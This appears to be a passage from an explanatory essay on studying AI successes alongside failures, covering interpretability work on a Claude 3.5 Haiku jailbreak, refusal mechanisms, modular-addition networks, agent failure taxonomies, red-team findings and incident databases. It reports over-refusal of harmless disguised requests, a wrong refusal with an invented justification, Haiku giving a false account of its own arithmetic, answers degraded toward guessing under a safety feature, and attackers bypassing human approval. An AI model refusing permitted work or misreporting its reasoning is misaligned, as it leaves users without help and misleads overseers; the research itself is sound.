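Haiku had a mechanism for refusing such requests, but it became active too late. Someone who saw only the instructions Haiku gave might have concluded that it had never learned to refuse, or that it wanted to help, but neither explanation is needed. *Jailbroken* (2023) attributed jailbreaks in general to conflicts between training goals or to gaps in what safety training covers, and this one may involve both.

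### The attack that failed

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an attack that disguised the same word differently, which Haiku refused. They had meant to use it only as a baseline. They expected it to bring Haiku closer to complying but fail, so that comparing it with the successful attack would isolate what made the difference. Haiku refused it in much the same way as it refused the plain request, which gave them no reason to doubt that expectation.

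In the graph, the refusal came from features for bombs, which fed the harmful-request features directly. There seemed to be no features for making a bomb. This was hard to reconcile with the first attack, where recognising the subject had not been enough to cause a refusal. The bomb feature couldn't be the whole explanation either, because it was even more active when a user plainly asked how to detect a bomb, and Haiku answers that question.

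If "make" contributed so little, replacing it with "detect" shouldn't change the outcome. Chen and Lindsey made that replacement, and Haiku still refused, even though the question was now harmless.

| Question | Asked plainly | First disguise | Second disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | Refuses | Partly complies, then refuses | Refuses |
| How to detect a bomb | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

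The first row alone does not show whether Haiku recognised the dangerous request under the second disguise or was reacting to the disguise itself. Haiku would refuse the harmful question in either case, so that refusal has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The harmless question can distinguish the two explanations. Further tests confirmed that this disguise made Haiku more likely to refuse than plain wording did, though Chen and Lindsey give no rates and present the work as preliminary.

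Once examined, the safeguard's success was therefore as informative as its failure. The label "refused" had covered two mechanisms, one that depended on the idea of making a bomb and one that didn't. Anyone could have discovered this without an attribution graph by putting the harmless question in the same disguise. But a correct refusal, like the space shuttle Atlantis's successful flight, gives people little reason to check.

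The wrong refusal also contained a false explanation. Haiku wrote that it didn't give advice about creating explosives, although the user had asked about detecting them. Chen and Lindsey traced the word "creating" to a combination of the subject of bombs and a tendency to name something Haiku would refuse. When they suppressed the features for saying "bomb", Haiku instead declined to help identify particular people, another thing it refuses to do. When they suppressed the refusal features, the sentence correctly named bomb detection, which Haiku doesn't normally refuse to help with. Once it had started to refuse, Haiku seems to have supplied a reason that fitted the sentence. Pressure for coherence kept this mistaken refusal going, as it had the first attack.

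### What the graph could not explain

Chen and Lindsey never found out what caused the refusal. When they traced the harmful-request features backwards, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent activity that their tool could not express as features. They guessed that the disguise resembled attacks Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support this.

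*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides some indirect support from other models. Harmful training examples also contain harmless wording. In the models' internal activity, the harmless requests they wrongly refused were closer to that wording than the ones they accepted. A disguise might trigger refusals in the same way. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews a simpler explanation, that alarming words trigger refusals by themselves. That can't fully explain Haiku's behavior, because it answered the same question when the word was undisguised.

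Judging by their labels, a few features in the published graph appeared to be specifically about making bombs, which would have contradicted Chen and Lindsey's account. They found that the example texts illustrating these features were too narrow. One of the features also responded to usernames containing "bomb" and to the bomb emoji.

The graph of the first attack has a different gap. It shows only active features, so it can't explain why the refusal features were so inactive after Haiku wrote the disguised word. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) tries to fill this gap by searching for safety features that should respond to a harmful prompt but are suppressed.

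### Refusals with and without a comparison group

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a larger scale. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects, first plainly and then in disguise. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
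|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused disguised harmless requests as often as disguised harmful ones, so a refusal gave no information about whether the request was harmful. When the requests were plain, it was about nine times as likely to refuse a harmful one as a harmless one. For Qwen, disguising the requests lowered that ratio from about 8 to 3. Tests of such attacks usually include only harmful requests, and by that measure Llama looks the safest.

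The models refused for different reasons. The disguised requests in these tests come with standard surrounding text. When Zhang and colleagues kept that text but left the request readable, Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests, while Qwen refused 12%. Llama was reacting mostly to the surrounding text, and Qwen mostly to the disguise. With another disguise, Mistral refused all the requests because it couldn't read any of them. The researchers did not establish what happened inside the models, and they withdrew an attempt to explain it with probes.

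Leaving harmless requests out of a test can also hide an improvement. Tülu's developers published versions of the model from successive stages of its later training. From the first version to the last, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a drop small enough to be chance, while refusals of disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. The model had become much better at telling the two apart, but a test with only harmful requests would have shown no change or a slight decline.

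### How many mechanisms there are

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activity controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues looked for such directions in 11 kinds of refusal, including wrong refusals of harmless requests. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them strongly enough made the three models they tested refuse most requests, harmful or not. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models phrased the refusal.

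Joad and colleagues learned more from removing directions. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were, for example, incomplete or beyond their abilities. The researchers concluded that the different kinds of refusal share a common core but also have features of their own. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studies one of the same models, Gemma-2-9B, and favours explaining refusal by two separate circuits rather than two detectors that feed a shared mechanism. The two studies divided refusals differently and intervened on different features, so it isn't clear how much they conflict.

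Haiku also has a safety mechanism that can lower its accuracy without making it refuse. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave it 129 questions with two possible answers each. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful purpose. In 93% of cases, the features that mark a correct answer were still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. A feature that is normally active when Haiku declines a request and offers an alternative was interfering with the attention heads that pick out the answer. Weakening this feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

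The score of 48.1% is about what guessing would produce, while a model that reliably chose the wrong option would score close to zero. The wrong answers therefore fit interference better than a consistent plan to mislead, though the average could come from a mixture of the two. They are capability failures if the standard is accuracy, but they may count as successes if the aim is to withhold help from someone who intends harm.

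Lindsey and colleagues caution that different jailbreaks probably work in different ways, so their one case is weak evidence about the rest. *HARC* (2026) supports this with measurements of three kinds of attack on other models. One kind activated the model's internal signal for harm but suppressed its signal for refusal, another did the reverse, and the third suppressed both.

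## Mechanisms found by studying correct behaviour

Some of the most detailed explanations of neural networks come from studying networks that were doing their task correctly. The most complete is of a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training sums but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of those right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

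The trained network turns addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines these to get the sine and cosine of the total. It then scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers.

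For 9 + 5, the answer 2 scores cos 360° = 1. The answer 3 scores cos 330° = 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock from 2, scores cos 180° = −1.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, and with 113 numbers on the circle the gap would almost disappear. So the network adds up the scores from five circles with different spacings. On a second 12-hour clock that moves 150° for every hour, for example, the answer 2 still scores 1, but 3 scores −0.87, which cancels its 0.87 on the first clock. The right answer now totals 2, and no wrong answer totals more than 1.

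Nanda and colleagues found the method by examining the network's weights and activity. These rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. A formula using only the five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five wave frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

Understanding the trained network also helped them explain its earlier failures. They could now measure how much of the rotation method was present at each stage of training, and they found that it had been building up well before accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers. So for a while the network got new sums wrong although it had already learned a method that works, much like the models that could match brackets but didn't. The rotations would have been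 very hard to discover from those wrong answers.

### Two networks that are always right

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and compared two that got every sum right. One seemed to use the rotation method, which they called the Clock. The other had a simpler design that made it harder to multiply two inputs together, which the Clock requires. They concluded that this second network used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

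The Pizza averages the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is halfway from the centre to 7, and the midpoint of 8 and 6 is further out on the same line. Every pair that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the line through 7 and 1, so the network can get the answer from which line the midpoint is on. This fails for 10 + 4, because those numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which is on every line. Using several circles solves the problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

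The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The table shows the score each method would give to the right answer on a single 12-hour circle.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

So the two methods should produce different levels of confidence, even when all the answers are correct. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where confidence depends entirely on the distance between the numbers, to 1, where distance makes no difference. The suspected Pizza network scored 0.17 and the suspected Clock network 0.85. A second test compared how sensitive the output was to small changes in each of the two inputs. The Pizza method starts by adding the inputs, so changing either one should have the same effect. The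 effects had a cosine similarity of 99% in the suspected Pizza network and 33% in the suspected Clock network.

Neither test required the networks to make errors. The team later used errors as confirmation, but had to damage the networks to get them, by reducing each network's representation of the numbers to a single circle. The suspected Pizza network then got only 32.8% of sums right and failed at particular distances, as predicted, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

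Researchers have since disputed that these are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed hundreds of networks, as well as the two that Zhong and colleagues had published. Activity in the supposed Clock network formed the same disc shape as in the Pizza network and also depended on the distance between the numbers. They concluded that both designs learn the same algorithm and that a true Clock doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that the networks share one abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences. The two original networks still differ on Zhong and colleagues' measures, so the dispute is partly about how different two mechanisms must be to count as different algorithms.

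### Capitals, rhymes and sums in Claude

Nobody has explained a large language model as completely as these small networks, but Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced several correct answers. When they prompted it with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". It might have repeated a similar sentence from its training data, or first identified the state as Texas and then the capital of Texas as Austin.

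The attribution graph contained a two-step path through features for Texas, alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step path, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, which it wouldn't be expected to do if it were reciting a memorised sentence about Dallas. A wrong answer to the original prompt could also have been a clue, but an ambiguous one. If Haiku had said "Houston", it might have got as far as Texas and failed at the second step, or it might have just named another big city that often appears near "Dallas" in text.

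The team also studied how Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Anthropic says the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, and expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. Instead, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they added "green", the line ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. These changes worked only when made at the line break.

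Planning and improvisation can both produce a good couplet, so the researchers could not have learned from the poem alone which had happened. It is also unclear how often Haiku plans. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the tool may have lacked the right features or Haiku may not have planned. In a random sample of 25 poems, 70% of the time Haiku ended the line with a word the researchers had planted. This shows that a planned word can usually determine how the line ends, but not that Haiku usually plans one.

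Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 was less like a person's. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed that it ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95. One feature in the second path was also active outside arithmetic questions, when Haiku had to complete the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku wrote 1998.

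When someone asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, so this account was false. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process. Haiku's account describes a valid way to get the right answer, so a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the text alone. The researchers could recognise this failure only because they had traced how Haiku added the numbers correctly.

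### Chess ideas for grandmasters

A system that is better than any person at a task may have learned things that nobody knows. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than the best human players. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of its ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

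"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with the ones it considered and rejected, and searched for directions in AlphaZero's activity that separated the two. To find positions where advanced ideas mattered, the researchers picked those where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They kept only the ideas that they could teach to another network and that were not already typical of human games.

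In the test, four grandmasters solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred play in those positions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better on the second set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. This is encouraging but far from conclusive. Each person solved only a dozen or so puzzles in each phase, so the smallest gain amounts to about one puzzle. There was also no comparison group to show how much they would have gained from practice alone. Finally, an answer counted as right if it agreed with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable standard for chess but would be risky for a system whose judgement people had less reason to trust.

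Grandmasters could hardly have learned to play better from AlphaZero's blunders, though the blunders could have revealed its weaknesses. The method still needed a comparison group, for which it used lines that AlphaZero rejected and never played.

Strong play can also rest on ideas that are hard for people to recognise. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. It identified human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from the network's early layers, but only 50% to 65% from its deeper layers. The deeper layers might use unfamiliar concepts, or they might discard the familiar ones once these have helped to choose a move.

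### Which explanations reach the reader

The examples from Haiku probably make the model look tidier than it is. They come from the quarter or so of prompts that the method could explain, and Lindsey and colleagues call them "success cases" and "a biased sample". They add that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Haiku handles half of all prompts with simple mechanisms and half with complicated ones. If researchers can explain 45% of the simple cases and 5% of the complicated ones, they will explain a quarter of the prompts overall, but 90% of the explanations they publish will describe simple mechanisms. A reader could easily conclude that the model is mostly simple. This is the same selection bias that Denrell described in studies of surviving firms, with published explanations in place of firms.

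Current tools also work much better on short answers, such as a state capital or a two-digit sum, than on an hour of work by an agent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that most methods for finding mechanisms explain why a model produced one particular token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens is still hard to explain. Anthropic said in 2025 that each graph took a few hours of human effort to understand, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

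Researchers also don't often check whether a mechanism exists in other models. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of how training shapes networks, people who find a mechanism in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in the same model trained from a different random seed. Modular addition is an exception, because researchers have compared hundreds of networks trained on it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how training produces the rotations and why they appear so reliably.

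Several papers report failures in interpretability research. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) examined and ran the code from research projects and could not reproduce some of the results. One project claimed to have found the parts of a model that deal with unanswerable questions, but removing those parts had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence for such mechanisms does not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested a standard score for proposed mechanisms, partly on models whose true mechanisms were known, and found that the worse of two candidates can score higher.

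### Explanations that miss the errors

An explanation can also fit a model's successes while missing what makes it fail. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on circuits, small sets of a network's parts that supposedly carry out a task. To test a circuit, researchers typically replace the activity of the other parts with an average and check whether the model behaves as before.

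One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the right answer is Anna. GPT-2 small, which could choose only between the two names, was wrong less than 1% of the time. The team tested four circuits, one of which other researchers had worked out by hand. The circuits gave the same answer as GPT-2 small 97.3% to 99.5% of the time when it was right, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of the time when it was wrong. The handmade circuit reproduced only 15% of the model's errors but would still agree with it on almost 99% of all sentences, so an overall score would hide how poorly the circuit reproduces errors.

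The team then searched for the parts missing from the handmade circuit. Adding back 63 contributions from attention heads raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41%. Some of the added parts carried information about the object in the sentence, such as the ball. In the circuit, this information could disrupt the heads that normally stop the model from repeating the giver's name. Replacing it with information from an otherwise identical sentence about a snack restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced.

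Part of the gap may exist because errors tend to be close calls, which a small inaccuracy in a circuit can reverse. When the team compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, the gap shrank in several tests with science questions but remained in every test with names. Most of the circuits tested did not account for errors and correct answers about equally well, but one for a different task, completing the documentation of a computer program, reproduced 69% of the model's errors and 66% of its correct answers.

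Giving errors more weight in the search for a circuit helped only partly. When errors made up half of the total weight, the average share of errors reproduced in the names task rose from 9% to 37%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 99% to 91%. Zhang, Geng and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of agreement separately. They regard reproducing a model's errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation, since a circuit could produce the same wrong answers through a different mechanism.

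## Lists of failure types drawn from failed runs

A language model working as an agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The record of those steps, called a trace, can run to thousands of lines, and the fault that caused a failure may be anywhere in it. Researchers therefore read many traces and sort the faults they find into a **failure taxonomy**, a list of named types arranged in groups.

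*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists types of failure in systems where several agents with different roles share a task. Many later studies have used the list. The team collected traces from seven such systems on more than 200 tasks, such as writing programs and solving maths problems. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer.

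### How the researchers agreed on the types

The annotators read 150 traces, noted what went wrong and grouped similar notes into categories, rather than starting with a fixed list. Several of them then labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agree 94% of the time.

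The team then had a language model label more than 1,600 traces. The final taxonomy has 14 types in three groups.

| Group | Share of labels | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) |

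A high kappa shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but not that the labels identify causes. Two people can agree that an agent repeated itself and both be wrong that this made the run fail.

Agreement may also be lower when other people use the labels. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reduced the taxonomy to four categories and trained three annotators to use them. The annotators' kappa was 0.62 when they had to pick the main category for each failed run. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges could disagree about the type of failure even with the same inputs and definitions.

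### Using the list to repair systems

Cemri and colleagues tried two separate repairs on ChatDev. One rewrote the prompts that define the agents' roles, and the other changed how the agents pass work to each other. ChatDev originally succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%), compared with 11 (34.4%) with the new prompts and 13 (40.6%) with the new organisation. With so few tasks, luck could account for much of the improvement.

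On another system, AG2, a better prompt raised accuracy but also raised the number of labelled failures. Both can rise because the labels mark failures in how the agents worked, and a run with several of these can still produce the right result.

Luan and colleagues asked whether repairs fix what went wrong or just give the system another try. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks, which produced 536 failures in 600 runs. Rerunning only the failures will probably show some improvement even if nothing has changed, because some tasks may succeed by chance and there are no earlier successes to lose. The ChatDev comparison avoids this problem because it used success rates on the whole set of tasks. When Luan and colleagues reran the failed tasks without repairs, the same failure came back only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness set to zero.

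Among methods that restarted each task, the best repaired 6.90% of the failures (about 37) in up to three attempts. The team then replayed each failed run up to a suspicious step and gave the agent advice suited to the category of fault. For example, it would tell an agent that was going in circles to choose an action that made progress. With one attempt per run, this approach repaired 20.15% of the failures (about 108). This is decent evidence that the categories help people choose a repair, although four in five of the failures remained.

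### What a list of failures leaves out

To know whether a fault makes failure more likely, one also has to know how often it occurs in successful runs. Suppose there are 100 failed runs and 100 successful ones, and two faults occur in both groups.

| | Skipped a check | Forgot an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with the fault | 60 | 20 |
| Successful runs with the fault | 50 | 2 |
| Likelihood ratio for failure | 1.2 | 10 |
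| Chance that a run with the fault failed | 55% | 91% |
| Failures avoided by removing the fault, if it is a cause | about 11 | about 10 |

A skipped check raises the chance of failure only from 50% to 55%, so it is weak evidence of why any particular run failed. A forgotten instruction is much stronger evidence. But someone who read only the failed runs would rank the skipped check first, because it is three times as common in them.

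The last row is more useful for deciding what to repair. Of the 90 runs without a skipped check, 40 failed. If the 110 runs that skipped it had failed at the same rate, 49 would have failed instead of 60, or 11 fewer. The same calculation for the forgotten instruction gives 10 fewer. The two repairs would therefore be about equally useful, because skipped checks are common and a forgotten instruction usually makes a run fail. Calculating either number requires data from the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

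All this assumes that the faults cause the extra failures. A comparison group alone can't show that, because agents might skip checks more often on tasks that were too hard for them anyway.

### Researchers who looked at successful runs

Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs in an appendix. In MetaGPT, checks were missing or incomplete in 16.7% of the successful runs and 5.6% of the failed ones. Taken at face value, this would make a missing or incomplete check a sign of success, since it was three times as common in successful runs. But those percentages are consistent with 2 runs out of 12 and 1 out of 18, so changing a single label could remove most of the difference. The failure types that looked fatal, because they appeared only in failed runs, were also found in only one or two runs per system.

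Some of the same researchers worked with IBM on a larger comparison, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026). They labelled 310 traces of agents diagnosing faults in computer services. Kimi-K2 repeated steps, the most common failure type in the original taxonomy, in more than 90% of its successful runs. Even if it had done so in every failed run, the likelihood ratio would be at most about 1.1. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Repetition is often sensible in this work because an agent may have to check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering.

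Sebin and colleagues used the comparison to sort the types into "fatal" and "recoverable", but the division isn't very clean. They call incorrect checking the strongest predictor of failure across all three models they tested, yet they list it as recoverable because it also occurs in successful runs. A fault can fit both descriptions, which is a reason to report how common it is in failed and successful runs instead of choosing a label.

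Comparing failed runs with successful ones can also help locate a fault. *Reveree* (2026) studied agents that try to work out what a program does without its source code. Half of the 852 failed runs ended because the agent had used up its budget, so that would come first in a list of reasons for stopping. But when the researchers gave failed runs a bigger budget, the ones that still failed either used it up again or ran into another limit. On one set of puzzles, successful and failed runs looked similar until the agent had to identify the program's algorithm, a step reached by 76% of the successful runs and 46% of the failed ones. The main difficulty was understanding the details of the program.

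Other recent studies still label only failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy to failed runs and did not judge the successful ones, and *UniACE* (2026) did the same with its own taxonomy. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built a new taxonomy from failed runs and acknowledges that it doesn't capture every problem in correct ones. Correct runs probably contain many problems. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many coding agents pass their tests through brittle trial and error, in runs known as "Lucky Passes".

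### Comparing runs on the same task

Successful runs can be misleading if they come from easier tasks. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark, and suggested that stopping runs early could reduce wasted effort.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. They too found that every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. But agents take more steps on hard tasks and fail them more often. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed ones. A rule that stopped long runs might therefore cut off some that were about to succeed.

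The second comparison has the opposite weakness, because it holds the task fixed but not the agent, and stronger agents may work for longer. Together, the two comparisons show that a run's length alone is a poor sign of failure.

In the same study, agents that spent more of their steps on testing tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.50 across the 19 agents). But one agent solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on testing. Skipped checks would come at or near the top of a list made from that agent's failures, although they were just as typical of its successes.

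All 19 agents failed 12 tasks that had short, simple solutions, so there were no successful runs of those tasks to compare. Mehtiyev and Assunção instead compared them with 25 tasks that every agent solved and whose solutions were similarly short and simple. They read the traces and found that the best agents located the right file in all 12 failed tasks. In 10 of them, however, the agents misjudged where or how broadly to make the change, often treating a symptom instead of its cause.

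### Teaching people where a model fails

A list of failures can also warn users when not to trust a model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, proposed two measures for deciding which patterns are worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit it

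Coverage can be calculated from the model's mistakes alone, but the error ratio also requires its right answers. In the invented example, the skipped check has a coverage of 60% and an error ratio of 1.2, while the forgotten instruction has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 10. A vague pattern such as "complex problems" could cover nearly every mistake and still be useless, because the model also gets many complex problems right.

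The team looked for topics with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o had one such topic, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors.

They then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover these topics. One method showed GPT-4o only the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. Another contrasted those questions with ones the model had got right. When the basic versions of the two methods were compared, the errors-only method did better in six of seven comparisons. On the maths part of a general knowledge test, for example, the errors-only method's descriptions scored 4.47 out of 5 for how well they matched the known topics, compared with 2.93 for the contrasting method.

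This is some evidence that people can find failure patterns without a comparison group. But the score only measured whether a method found the known patterns, so reporting false ones didn't lower it. A method that uses only mistakes can't detect that a model usually gets a topic right. The researchers had also used right answers to decide which topics counted as failure patterns.

Finally, Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people about a model's strengths and weaknesses. Earlier work had found that such teaching did not make people more accurate when they answered questions with a model's help. Stringham and colleagues instead measured whether people could predict when the model would be wrong, and 18 improved. But people answered the same questions before and after the lesson, and there was no control group, so practice may explain part of the gain. Some people also applied the warnings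 too widely. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy at predicting the model's failures fell from 64% to 12%.

### Lists made partly by foresight

A taxonomy based on past runs can contain only faults that occurred in them. Cemri and colleagues' tasks involved no attacker, so their 14 types cover little about security. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes a taxonomy that drew on more than past failures. The company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's systems to find weaknesses, began with failures it had already found, then consulted experts across the company and interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from ones already known in other AI systems.

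Experts can list a failure before it has harmed anyone, but their predictions can be wrong. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) called the first version of the taxonomy "largely forward-looking" and reported that twelve months of attacks on real systems had confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. The update added seven categories, including one that the first version had hardly anticipated, for agents that operate a computer through its screen and can be misled by what appears there.

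In those tests, the safeguard that attackers got round most consistently was the requirement for a person to approve an agent's actions. One success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. But skilled attackers choose their targets and keep trying, so how often they succeed doesn't show how often the safeguard fails in ordinary use. (Taxonomies attached to incident databases have a similar problem, because they lack denominators.)

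### Naming, finding and routing faults

Even without a comparison group, a taxonomy gives people common names for faults, so two teams can tell whether they have the same problem. Testers can use it to decide what to look for, and Microsoft recommends its new categories as a checklist for red teams. It can also help teams send a fault to whoever can fix it. Sebin and colleagues, for example, suggest handling an agent's failure to stop in the software around the model, while a forged message between agents is a matter for a security team.

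*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* proposes using its taxonomy to detect failures early. Failure lists are harder to use for automatic monitoring, because a monitor must also avoid interrupting successful runs. A monitor that stopped an agent whenever the agent repeated a step would have interrupted more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successes.

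## Databases of AI incidents

The best-known record of what AI does in the outside world is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Such records seldom include successes, whereas researchers who sort an agent's failures into types can usually go back to its successful runs.

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that the idea came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which collect their failures systematically and learn from them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that specialist teams investigate air accidents and that the US National Transportation Safety Board makes the details public. The AI database, by contrast, has no investigators, and most of its material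 comes from the press.

### How a case gets in

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document through a web form. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the data in March 2025, it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. Most people had submitted only one report, while the most active submitters were current or former editors. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when the articles no longer added anything new, or when they ran out of time.

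The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) updated in October, defines an incident as a specific event involving harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The AI system must also have played an important part, so editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the harm. An event counts if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

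Editors check that a source supports the date, the harm and the involvement of AI, but they don't establish whether every allegation is true, which is why many titles contain "allegedly" or "reportedly". Under the guide, editors also shouldn't use the style of a system's output to guess which company built it.

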